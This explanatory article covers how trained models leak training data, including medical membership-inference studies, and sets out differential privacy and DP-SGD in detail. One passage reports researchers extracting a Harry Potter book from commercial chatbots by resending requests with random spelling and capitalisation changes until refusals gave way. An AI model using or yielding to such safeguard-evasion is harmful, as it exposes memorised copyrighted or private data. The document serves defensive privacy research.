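# Differential privacy as a defence against training-data leakage: what it guarantees, what it trusts, and where it stops

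## How trained models reveal their training data

A randomized algorithm is differentially private when adding or removing one input record changes the probability of any output by no more than a stated amount. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers developed this definition after attacks showed that published statistics can reveal the individual records behind them, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census. Trained models can also reveal records. People who could only query a model have found out whose records it was trained on, and have sometimes recovered the text of those records.

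### How a record leaves a trace

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to find good values. For each example in the training data, such as a chest X-ray with its diagnosis, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is far from the right one and low when it is close. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight alone were increased slightly. Moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss makes the model slightly better at diagnosing that X-ray.

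In practice the program takes examples in small groups called batches. If a batch holds B examples, and gᵢ is the gradient for example i alone (its per-example gradient), then one training step replaces the weights w with

w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

The update formula creates the privacy problem, because every record adds its own term to the sum, and the final weights are the starting weights minus the accumulated updates. Part of a record's term reflects patterns shared with thousands of other records, such as how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, but part may reflect something peculiar to one patient, such as an unusual rib. Fitting either one lowers the loss, and the update step does not distinguish between them.

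Developers usually train large models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge, mostly unlabelled collection of data, often text from the internet. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Sensitive data often comes in during fine-tuning, for instance when a hospital fine-tunes somebody else's general model on its own notes.

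### What an attacker can recover

Memorization is what makes the attacks possible. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, define it broadly: a model has memorized an example if one can recover, from the model itself, information about whether it trained on that example. A medical case shows how far this can go. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, took the language model Qwen3.5-9B and continued its pretraining on 378,035 family-medicine notes from 26,948 patients. They then prompted it with the sort of thing an appointment reminder contains: a patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. In 95.9% of its outputs the model reproduced passages from the training notes word for word. (Not all of that is a disclosure.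 Some 36% of the matching text was template wording, of the "negative for chest pain" kind.)

Membership inference is an attack to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The simplest version, which NIST credits to Yeom and colleagues, relies on the fact that training lowers the model's loss on the examples it uses. The attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, whom Ntumba interviewed for the college's news site, points out that membership reveals little when a model trained on a broad population. But if a model predicts from a routine blood test whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, a person whose blood test was in the training set very probably had cancer.

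Reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of a record from a trained model or from published aggregates. In one example that NIST describes, Balle and colleagues trained a second neural network to recover a training sample from the model under attack, assuming that the attacker already knows every other sample in the dataset. This very strong assumption is deliberate, because it tests the worst case.

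NIST uses "extraction" for attacks that get training data out of a generative model by prompting it. Ahmed and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model from 2025, to reproduce 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim.

How much an attacker can do also depends on access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, especially its architecture and weights; NIST's strictest definition also includes the training data. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gains most of this knowledge. Many realistic attackers fall in between. For example, they may lack the weights but have similar data with which to train models for comparison.

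### Average risk and the individual patient

Earlier studies of medical models found that membership inference worked about as well as guessing, but they measured its success across all the patients in a dataset. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June, measured it for each patient separately and got very different results.

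The team used seven clinical datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. One contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest radiographs, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI가 개인정보 유출… 또다른 통로될 수도* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report on the study. Each patient's data was therefore in about 100 of the training sets and missing from the rest. A model is usually more confident about a record it has trained on, so the team could measure the difference in confidence between models trained with a given patient's data and models trained without it.

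For some patients the attack succeeded almost every time, even though the aggregate result stayed close to random guessing. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients, and an attacker can identify ten of them with certainty but has to toss a coin for everyone else. The attacker's overall accuracy is 50.05%. A hospital that looked only at that number would conclude that the model is safe, even though it exposes ten patients.

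Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. When an evaluator pools the scores of many records and applies one threshold, the detection rate is the mean of the rates for the individual records. They also cite a case measured by Aerni and colleagues (2024), in which an attack tuned to wrongly flag a non-member one time in a thousand detected one particular record 99.9% of the time, while its average detection rate over the population was 4%.

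The work of Jälkö and colleagues is also a reason to take the exact numbers in such audits with some caution. Models that train on random halves of one fixed pool overlap heavily in their data, so they differ from each other less than models trained on fresh samples would. The gap between "in" and "out" then looks cleaner than it is. Knolle and colleagues score each patient by the AUC, which is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen model that trained on the patient above one that did not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If the models' confidence values follow bell curves with means μ and standard deviations s, then

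AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(s_in² + s_out²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sampling half the pool shrinks the variances to roughly half their proper size, which inflates the fraction inside the brackets by a factor of about 1.4. Jälkö and colleagues did not recompute the medical results. But suppose the bias applied in full: a measured AUC of 0.999 would come down to about 0.986. The list of patients at extreme risk might get shorter, and the people left on it would still be badly exposed.

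Dong-A Ilbo reports that in the skin-disease dataset, the share of patients whom the attacker could identify without error rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 as the team increased the size of the model. Larger models also diagnosed better, so the ones a hospital would normally want also exposed more patients.

Knolle and colleagues also found that the attack worked disproportionately well against underrepresented groups, whether they sorted patients by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or the way the images were taken. The newspaper gives figures for the emergency-department records. Among the riskiest 1% of the data, Black patients appeared 31% more often than their share of the whole dataset would predict, patients with a cancer diagnosis 18% more often, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for low incomes, 126% more often. The team attributes this to small groups' features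 standing out more and being encoded more distinctly by a model. An average therefore hides higher risks, which fall mostly on patients who have few others like them in the data. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether attacks other than membership inference show the same pattern.

### Removing names and filtering outputs

Removing names and other identifiers, the traditional way to protect medical data, does very little against membership inference. *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), the Technical University of Munich's account of its researchers' work, lists what the attacker needs: access to the model, computers running models trained on similar data, and the target's record, perhaps from an earlier data theft. The attacker therefore already knows whose record it is, and removing the name from the hospital's copy of an X-ray before training doesn't change how confident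 the model is about the X-ray.

Ronaghi and colleagues trained on identifiable notes and put names in their most productive prompts, so their results don't show how well redaction works. Redaction would at least remove the easiest way to target a patient, but a rare disease, an age and a town can together identify someone without a name. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR-trained AI could compromise patient privacy* reports that MIT researchers tested models trained on health records and found that patients with rare conditions may be more exposed even in de-identified datasets. The review *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* cites older work by Narayanan and colleagues, who re-identified people in a released dataset even though the publisher had perturbed the data and the attacker's background knowledge was imprecise.

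Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and restrict its output. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes one such defence for classifiers, rounding or cutting off the confidence scores. This removes the fine detail that a membership attack uses. But NIST notes that researchers have also built attacks that need only the predicted label.

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests and put filters around them. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models with such safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue the first Harry Potter book, and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, so the researchers resent the request with random changes to the capitals, spelling and word order until it complied on attempt 258. GPT-4.1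 took 5,179 attempts and stopped again after the first chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book. Safeguards can evidently make extraction slower and more expensive. Another point in their favour is that most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered no more than a tenth of the text, even though the team mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorized. But how much protection a safeguard gave depended on the product and on how persistent the attacker was, and nobody could have known it in advance.

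A filter that looks for copied passages also misses facts that a model discloses in new words. Ronaghi and colleagues tested for such disclosure with six sensitive diagnoses. For each diagnosis they assembled 400 patients, 200 from the training data and 200 from outside it, and half of each group had the diagnosis. The comparison matters because a model might guess a diagnosis from age and sex alone, which would reflect knowledge about the population rather than a leak of anyone's record. The model did no better than chance when given only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status. When it was given the appointment details, its outputs separated patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUC of 0.91, and patients with HIV from those without with an AUC of 0.82. All such output filters sit between the model and the user, so they do not protect against someone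 who has the weights.

Knolle and colleagues recommend tightly controlling access to risky models and using differential privacy during training. Knolle told Physics World that the method gives a provable upper limit on the risk to any individual in the dataset, but that hospitals have hardly adopted it. The team adds that the protection must apply to each patient rather than each image, because one patient often contributes several images. DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks, adds noise to the training steps and usually reduces accuracy somewhat, whereas TUM describes differential privacy as making small changes to the training data that leave the model's calculations unaffected.

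No audit can provide that kind of upper limit, even if it is done patient by patient. An audit tries only the attacks its designers know on the patients in their data, and somebody may later find a better attack. A guarantee has to come from the training procedure itself and hold for every patient, including the one with the rarest disease in the dataset. Suppose the training is run twice, once with a patient's records and once without them, and an attacker is given one of the two results. The guarantee has to limit how much that patient's records can change what the attacker sees.

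## What differential privacy promises about one record

Call the hospital's dataset D, and call the same dataset without one patient's record D′. Training involves chance, for instance in the choice of batches, so each dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. Formally, a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, or (ε, δ)-DP, if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ (datasets that differ in one record) and every set S of possible outputs,

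P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, let S be the set of models that are over 90% confident about this patient's X-ray. Training with the X-ray produces a model in S with probability at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The same bound holds with D and D′ swapped, so it also limits how much rarer the X-ray can make any outcome. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 2,981 when ε is 8.

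These probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The datasets are fixed, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019) stress in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the patient being typical. An algorithm without randomness can meet the definition only if it ignores its input.

An old survey technique for embarrassing questions satisfies differential privacy. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is then 3/4 for a person whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for a person whose true answer is no. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. The pollster can still estimate the share p of true yeses, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

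*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the definition with ε alone and called it ε-indistinguishability. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ.

### What δ allows

The main reason for δ is that people wanted to use Gaussian noise. Suppose the hospital publishes its number of cancer patients plus a random error from a bell curve. One patient moves the true count by 1, which shifts the curve by 1. Near the middle the two curves have similar heights, but far out in the tails their ratio grows without limit, so no finite ε covers every outcome. The δ term absorbs the tails, where outcomes are very improbable anyway. (Noise from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, keeps the ratio bounded and needs no δ.)

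The probability that the e^ε limit fails can be greater than δ. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind DP-SGD, more or less describes δ as that probability. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) calls this interpretation a common mistake. For example, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the noisy count satisfies the definition at ε = 1 and δ = 0.127, but the ratio exceeds e^1 about 31% of the time, more than twice δ.

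The parameter δ limits the probability of an output that could not have occurred without the record. Gaussian noise never produces such an output, but the definition allows one. For example, an algorithm could pick one of n patients at random and publish that patient's whole file. Changing one patient's file changes the output probabilities by only 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes a patient every time. An acceptable δ therefore has to be far below 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, put the threshold at about ε²/n. For the 26,948 patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, 1/n is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ would be below it, but not far below.

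### Two kinds of neighbour

Papers define "differ in one record" in two ways. The 2006 definition compared datasets of equal length with one record replaced. The 2017 journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues) switched to adding or removing a record, and Abadi and colleagues also use add/remove for DP-SGD. Kifer and colleagues explain that the US Census Bureau used replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact population.

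The value of ε depends on whether the definition considers adding or removing a record, or replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with a given ε under add/remove may have up to 2ε under replacement. A guarantee under replacement, however, does not imply one under add/remove. For example, publishing the exact number of records has ε = 0 under replacement, because the number never changes, but it violates the add/remove definition at every finite ε with δ below 1. A reader comparing two papers' ε values should first check which definition each paper uses and its unit of privacy, since "one record" may be a single image or everything the hospital holds on a patient.

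### What an attacker can still find out

Membership inference fits the definition directly. Let S be the set of models that would make the attacker answer "member". If the patient was in the data, the attacker gives that answer with probability P[M(D) ∈ S], which is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If not, the probability is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate (FPR). So the definition becomes

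TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Now apply the definition to the opposite answer, "not a member", with D and D′ exchanged. That gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, or after rearranging,

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Both limits hold for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every attack on every pair of neighbours obeys both limits.

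Suppose an attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, and δ is 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1, the first inequality limits the true-positive rate to 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%. At ε = 2, the limit is 0.74%. At ε = 8, it is 298%, which rules nothing out, so only the mirror inequality limits the rate, to about 99.97%. Aerni and colleagues' attack detected one record 99.9% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. With this δ, any guarantee with ε below about 6.9 would have ruled that out.

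The same limit works for beliefs. Suppose the attacker thinks it 50% likely that the patient is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probabilities under D and D′. With δ = 0 (known as pure DP) the ratio is at most e^ε, so the attacker's confidence can rise to e^ε/(1 + e^ε) at most, about 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. An attacker who starts with less ends up with less:

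| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR (δ = 10⁻⁵) | Highest belief from a 50% prior (δ = 0) | Highest belief from a 1% prior (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits for an attacker who knows everything except whether this one record was in the data, and most outputs change the attacker's beliefs much less.

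When δ is above zero, a few outputs may shift beliefs further than the table allows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith proved a version of the guarantee for this case. It covers all n people at once and any prior beliefs, but it can fail with probability up to 4√(nδ). For 26,948 patients and δ = 10⁻⁵, that limit is above 1, so the theorem gives no assurance. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it is 0.7%.

### A comparison of two worlds

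Kasiviswanathan and Smith show with an example why no useful study can offer a stronger guarantee, that nobody learns anything about a patient from the model. An insurer that knows nothing about smoking reads a study linking it to lung disease and raises the premiums of every smoker, including Alice. The study has changed what the insurer believes about Alice and cost her money, but it would have done so whether or not she took part.

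DP limits only the difference that Alice's participation makes. It compares the world where the algorithm used her record with the world where it did not, and the guarantee does not cover anything an observer could conclude in both. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with a real study of smoking and cancer that followed its volunteers until 1972. Its results allow unwelcome predictions about a smoker born in 1985, but the researchers cannot have used that person's data, so it would be odd to call the predictions a breach of the smoker's privacy.

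### Post-processing

Nothing an attacker does with a model after getting it, such as prompting it a million times or training another model on its answers, can weaken the guarantee. Let g be any such procedure, and suppose first that it involves no chance. Then g(M(D)) falls in S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of outputs that g sends into S, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. If g does use chance, the same argument holds for each fixed outcome of its coin flips, and averaging over those outcomes gives the same guarantee.

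So a guarantee that covers the weights also covers anything anyone does with them. It holds against a customer who can only query the model and against someone who downloads the weights, whether or not the chatbot's filters work. It also holds against attackers with better computers and more background data than anyone has today. The one condition is that g must not use the records themselves. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model on the same patients' records, or publishes the model's accuracy on each patient, it has used their data again, and that use needs its own privacy accounting.

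### Composition

Suppose two hospitals with some patients in common each train a model, one with ε₁-differential privacy and the other with ε₂-differential privacy. An attacker who gets both models sees a pair of outputs (a, b). The hospitals' random choices are independent, so the probability of the pair is the product of the two probabilities. A shared patient's records can multiply the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂. The product can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the epsilons add up. This still holds if the second hospital chooses its method after looking at the first hospital's model, as long as that method is ε₂-differentially private whatever the first model was. The deltas also add up, and *Our Data, Ourselves* has a short proof that T uses of an (ε, δ) algorithm are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private.

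Adding the ε values often overstates the total privacy loss. If a pollster asks the survey question twice, with fresh coins each time, a person whose true answer is yes says "yes" both times with probability 9/16, and the likelihood ratio is then 9, the worst case. But with probability 6/16 the two answers contradict each other and the pollster learns nothing. As the number of releases grows, they become less likely to all point the same way, so allowing a little extra δ can lower the total ε a lot. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 each, addition gives a total ε of 10. A formula by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, which Kairouz and colleagues cite and then improve to the exact worst case, gives about 5.9 at an extra δ of 10⁻⁵. A training run repeats a release thousands of times, so it depends heavily on this kind of reduction.

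Many older privacy methods do not compose. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others on details such as age and postcode. Suppose two hospitals each publish such a table, and a patient has visited both for the same illness. Each table places the patient in a group of ten people with ten different diagnoses, but only one diagnosis appears in both groups. Both tables are k-anonymous, yet together they reveal the patient's illness. k-anonymity is also a property of the finished table, whereas DP is a property of the process that produces a release.

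### Groups of records

What if a patient contributed several records, or a whole family is in the data? Let D₀ be the full dataset, and remove the k records one at a time until Dₖ is left. Each step is a step between neighbours. With δ = 0 each changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the group as a whole gets a guarantee of kε. With δ above zero, substitute each inequality into the one before it:

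P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The second term grows fast. If each image has a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the calculated guarantee for a patient with ten images is ε = 10 and δ = 0.13, which is almost no protection. This is why Knolle and colleagues call for protection per patient. The bound is a worst case, and the true loss may be smaller. For example, Che, Xu and Yuan's *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) calculates exactly how much k copies of one record can influence a model under pure DP. For two or more copies, the influence is strictly less than a simple kε implies.

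Dwork and colleagues also extend the chain to all n records to show why ε can't be tiny. If ε were much smaller than 1/n, nε would be close to zero, and any two datasets of n records would produce nearly the same output. The model would be very private but would have learned almost nothing from the data.

### The whole trade-off curve

A single (ε, δ) pair is a crude description of an algorithm. The noisy count satisfies the definition at ε = 1 with δ = 0.127, and also at ε = 4.38 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and at every pair in between. Dong and colleagues therefore describe privacy with a curve. For each false-positive rate α, the trade-off function f(α) is the lowest rate of missed members that any attack can achieve. A higher curve means more privacy. The pair (ε, δ) corresponds to a curve made of straight lines,

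f(α) = max{ 0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α) }

where the last two terms are the two testing inequalities again, in terms of misses. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) also treats the pair and its curve as equivalent.

For Gaussian noise the true curve has a simple form. Imagine somebody draws one number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred either at 0 or at μ, and asks which it was. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling D from D′ is always at least as hard as that. The curve is

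G_μ(α) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. To get this guarantee for a published number, find its sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change it, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of sensitivity/μ. The outputs under D and D′ are then two bell curves of equal width, at most μ standard deviations apart, which is the guessing game just described. Groups are easy to handle as well, since k records get kμ.

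If the record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the attacker does best by setting the threshold halfway between the two centres, and is right with probability Φ(μ/2). That is 60% at μ = 0.5, 69% at μ = 1, 93% at μ = 3 and 99.9% at μ = 6. Dong and colleagues call the first three values of μ reasonably private, borderline and basically non-private.

The noisy count has sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, so its μ is 1 and no attack on it can be right more than 69% of the time at even odds. Somebody who knew only that it satisfies ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would calculate a limit of 98.8%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the curve limits the true-positive rate to 1.8%, while the (ε, δ) pair limits it only to 8.0%. The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the pair leaves out most of what is known about it. An algorithm with an alarming ε may therefore still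 protect people quite well, and the curve is needed to tell whether it does.

### A property of the algorithm

All these statements are about the procedure M, not any particular model it produces. Two models, one trained with DP and one without, could by chance have identical weights. Only the first would have the guarantee, and nobody could tell from the files which one it was. Anyone who downloads a model with a stated ε is therefore relying on a description of how someone else trained it.

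A DP algorithm may publish the truth about somebody. The coin-flip survey records a person's real answer three times out of four, but it still protects them because nobody else can tell whether the recorded answer is the real one.

DP limits what the output adds about one record, even for someone who already has the rest. It does not keep the dataset secret, and the people who run the training see all of it. The analysis also allows for a well-informed attacker. Kifer and colleagues assume that the attacker may have the source code, and Abadi and colleagues allow for one who controls some or all of the other training records.

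A DP model can also still memorize some of its training data. Che and colleagues score a model between 0 and 1 on a record, for example by the probability it assigns to the correct next word. They measure memorization as the difference between the average score with the record in training and the average without it. Under pure DP this difference can be as large as tanh(ε/2), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8, and they show that some algorithms reach this limit.

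Extraction also depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. If a guess would succeed with probability κ, then under pure DP the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε · κ. For example, a single guess at a random four-digit PIN in a patient's notes has a 0.01% chance of being right, and a model trained at ε = 1 can raise that to at most 0.027%. At ε = 8 the limit is 30%, which is poor protection. But for a random ten-digit number at the same ε = 8, the limit is about three in ten million.

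## How DP-SGD trains a model and counts its privacy cost

DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, where the developer can easily limit how far one record moves the weights. Adding noise only to the finished weights would require knowing how far one record can move them over the whole of training, and Abadi and colleagues point out that nobody generally has a useful limit for neural networks. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Others had added noise during training before Abadi and colleagues' 2016 paper, which mainly contributed a much better way to calculate the total privacy loss.

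### One training step

Suppose the hospital has n training examples. Before training, it chooses a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η, a number of steps T and a group size L. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random group of examples, including each one independently with probability q = L/n (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the group separately.
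3. Clip each gradient, which means replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add to every coordinate of the sum a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
5. Divide the result by L, multiply it by η and subtract it from the weights.

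Abadi and colleagues call the group a "lot" to distinguish it from the smaller batches the computer may split it into to save memory. The size of a lot varies from step to step and averages L.

Suppose a model has two weights, a lot contains three examples whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 2 and 10, and the clipping bound C is 1.

| Gradient | Length | Divided by | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
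| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| (8, −6) | 10 | 10 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The clipped gradients add up to (1.1, 0.8). With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 0.5), which makes the sum (0.4, 1.3). Dividing by L = 3 gives about (0.13, 0.43), and with η = 0.1 the two weights fall by about 0.013 and 0.043.

Without clipping or noise, the sum would have been (8.3, −3.6). The third example would have dominated it, and the second weight would have gone up instead of down. So clipping can change the direction of the step as well as its length, and this is one of its costs. A larger C distorts the direction less, but it also brings more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. (That median depends on the private data too, so a strict guarantee has to account for it, unless the developer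 estimates it from public data.)

In this tiny lot, the noise is about as large as the signal. In a 600-example lot, the sum of the clipped gradients can be hundreds of units long if most of them point in similar directions, while the noise in each coordinate is no larger.

Clipping each example's gradient separately is awkward because ordinary training software computes only the average gradient of a whole batch, which is faster. Abadi and colleagues had to add a special operation for per-example gradients, and it did not work for convolutional layers, the standard building block of image models. Tools have since improved, and *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google library that trained models at 41% to 100% of normal speed, depending on their type and size.

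### Why one step is private

Remove the third example from the lot above, and the clipped sum changes from (1.1, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.4). The distance between those two points is exactly 1. Adding or removing any record changes the sum by at most C, because the record contributes one term and clipping limits that term's length. The sum therefore has sensitivity C, even if the record is a mislabelled X-ray or somebody designed it to have a gigantic gradient. (Under the replacement definition the limit is 2C, since one term goes out and another comes in.)

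Many developers clip gradients only to keep training stable, but they usually clip after averaging, which does not protect individual records. In the example, clipping only the average to length 1 would let the third record move the clipped average by 1.6. In general, one record could move it by up to 2C, however large the lot. Clipping each example before averaging reduces this maximum to C/L.

DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC in every direction. Adding or removing one record shifts the centre of the noisy sum's distribution by at most C, and only the sum's position along the line between the two centres carries information about the record. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019) uses this to reduce the problem to telling apart two one-dimensional bell curves, centred at 0 and 1, both with standard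 deviation σ. The same σ therefore gives the same guarantee regardless of how many weights the model has. In the terms of Dong and colleagues, the noisy sum satisfies μ-Gaussian DP with μ = 1/σ. Suppose the record is equally likely to be in the data or not, and an attacker knows that if it is in the data, it is in this lot. At σ = 4, an attacker who sees the noisy sum can guess whether the record is in the data with at most 55% accuracy.

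Because L is a fixed number, dividing by it and updating the weights are post-processing and add no privacy loss. Dividing by the number of examples actually in the lot is a different algorithm, which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats as a separate variant.

### What random sampling adds

In most steps a given record is not in the lot, and then it has no influence at all. Let p be the probability that the step's output falls in some set S when the record is absent. If the record is in the lot, the noise limits that probability to e^ε · p + δ. The record gets into the lot with probability q, so overall

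P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (1 − q) · p + q · (e^ε · p + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · p + qδ

Since p is also the probability of S under D′, the step satisfies differential privacy with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ

For small ε, ε′ is roughly q · ε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves the bound in both directions and shows that no better one holds in general. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives a method for deriving similar results for other ways of sampling. The version above relies on sampling each record independently, so that one record's presence reveals nothing about which others are in the lot. It also relies on keeping the lot's membership secret. If an attacker knows that a record was in a particular lot, the record has only the weaker guarantee, ε, for that step.

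In a training run with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, the noisy sum for a given lot satisfies ε = 1.18 at δ = 10⁻⁷. Sampling reduces this to ε = 0.022 at δ = 10⁻⁹, which is a very strong guarantee for a single step. But training for 100 epochs takes 10,000 steps, where an epoch is the number of steps that process n examples on average. Adding up ε and δ over all the steps gives ε ≈ 224 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is practically no protection.

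### The moments accountant

Most of that 224 comes from adding up worst cases. As with the pollster's repeated coin flips, a better calculation has to look at the whole range of possible outputs. Draw an output o from M(D), the algorithm run with the record, and define the privacy loss as

Z = ln( P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o] )

(For continuous outputs, these are probability densities.) The privacy loss measures how strongly the output suggests that the record was in the data. It is a random variable because the output is random, and it is negative when the output suggests that the record was absent. For plain Gaussian noise, the loss also follows a bell curve, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. At σ = 4, these are about 0.03 and 0.25, so nearly half the time the output suggests that the record was absent when it was in fact present.

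The probabilities multiply over a training run, so the losses add up. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its total loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is because any set S of outputs can be split into those with loss at most ε and those with a higher loss. The first group is at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the second has total probability at most δ.

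What remains is to bound the tail of a sum of 10,000 random numbers. Abadi and colleagues use the moment generating function, which is the average of e^(λZ) for a chosen positive number λ. The larger λ is, the more weight it gives to rare, high losses. Write A(λ) for the logarithm of this average, at its highest over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all possible earlier outputs. The average for a sum of independent losses is the product of the separate averages, so the logarithms add up:

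A_total(λ) ≤ A₁(λ) + A₂(λ) + … + A_T(λ)

Training steps are not independent, since each starts from weights that the earlier ones produced. The inequality still holds because each Aₜ already covers the worst possible earlier outputs.

To get back to ε and δ, use Markov's inequality, which says that a positive random variable exceeds a number x with probability at most its average divided by x. Applied to e^(λZ), it gives

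P[Z ≥ ε] ≤ e^(A_total(λ) − λε)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ( A_total(λ) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

This is valid for every λ, so the accountant (the program that does the calculation) tries a range of values and keeps the lowest ε. Abadi and colleagues found that whole numbers up to 32 were enough for their settings.

### The cost of one sampled step

It remains to find A(λ) for one step. Without the record, the output follows the bell curve m₀ centred at 0. With it, the output follows the mixture (1 − q)m₀ + q·m₁, where m₁ is the bell curve centred at 1. The ratio of the two is

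1 + q · (m₁/m₀ − 1)

Raising this to the power λ + 1 and averaging over m₀ gives the moment generating function. The first term of the expansion is 1. The term with q averages to zero, because m₀ and m₁ both have a total probability of 1. The first term that matters therefore contains q², and

A(λ) ≈ q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1) · λ(λ + 1)/2

with smaller terms in q³ and above. At q = 0.01, sampling cuts this cost to about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if every step used the whole dataset. So 10,000 steps on random 1% samples cost about as much privacy as a single noisy step on all the data.

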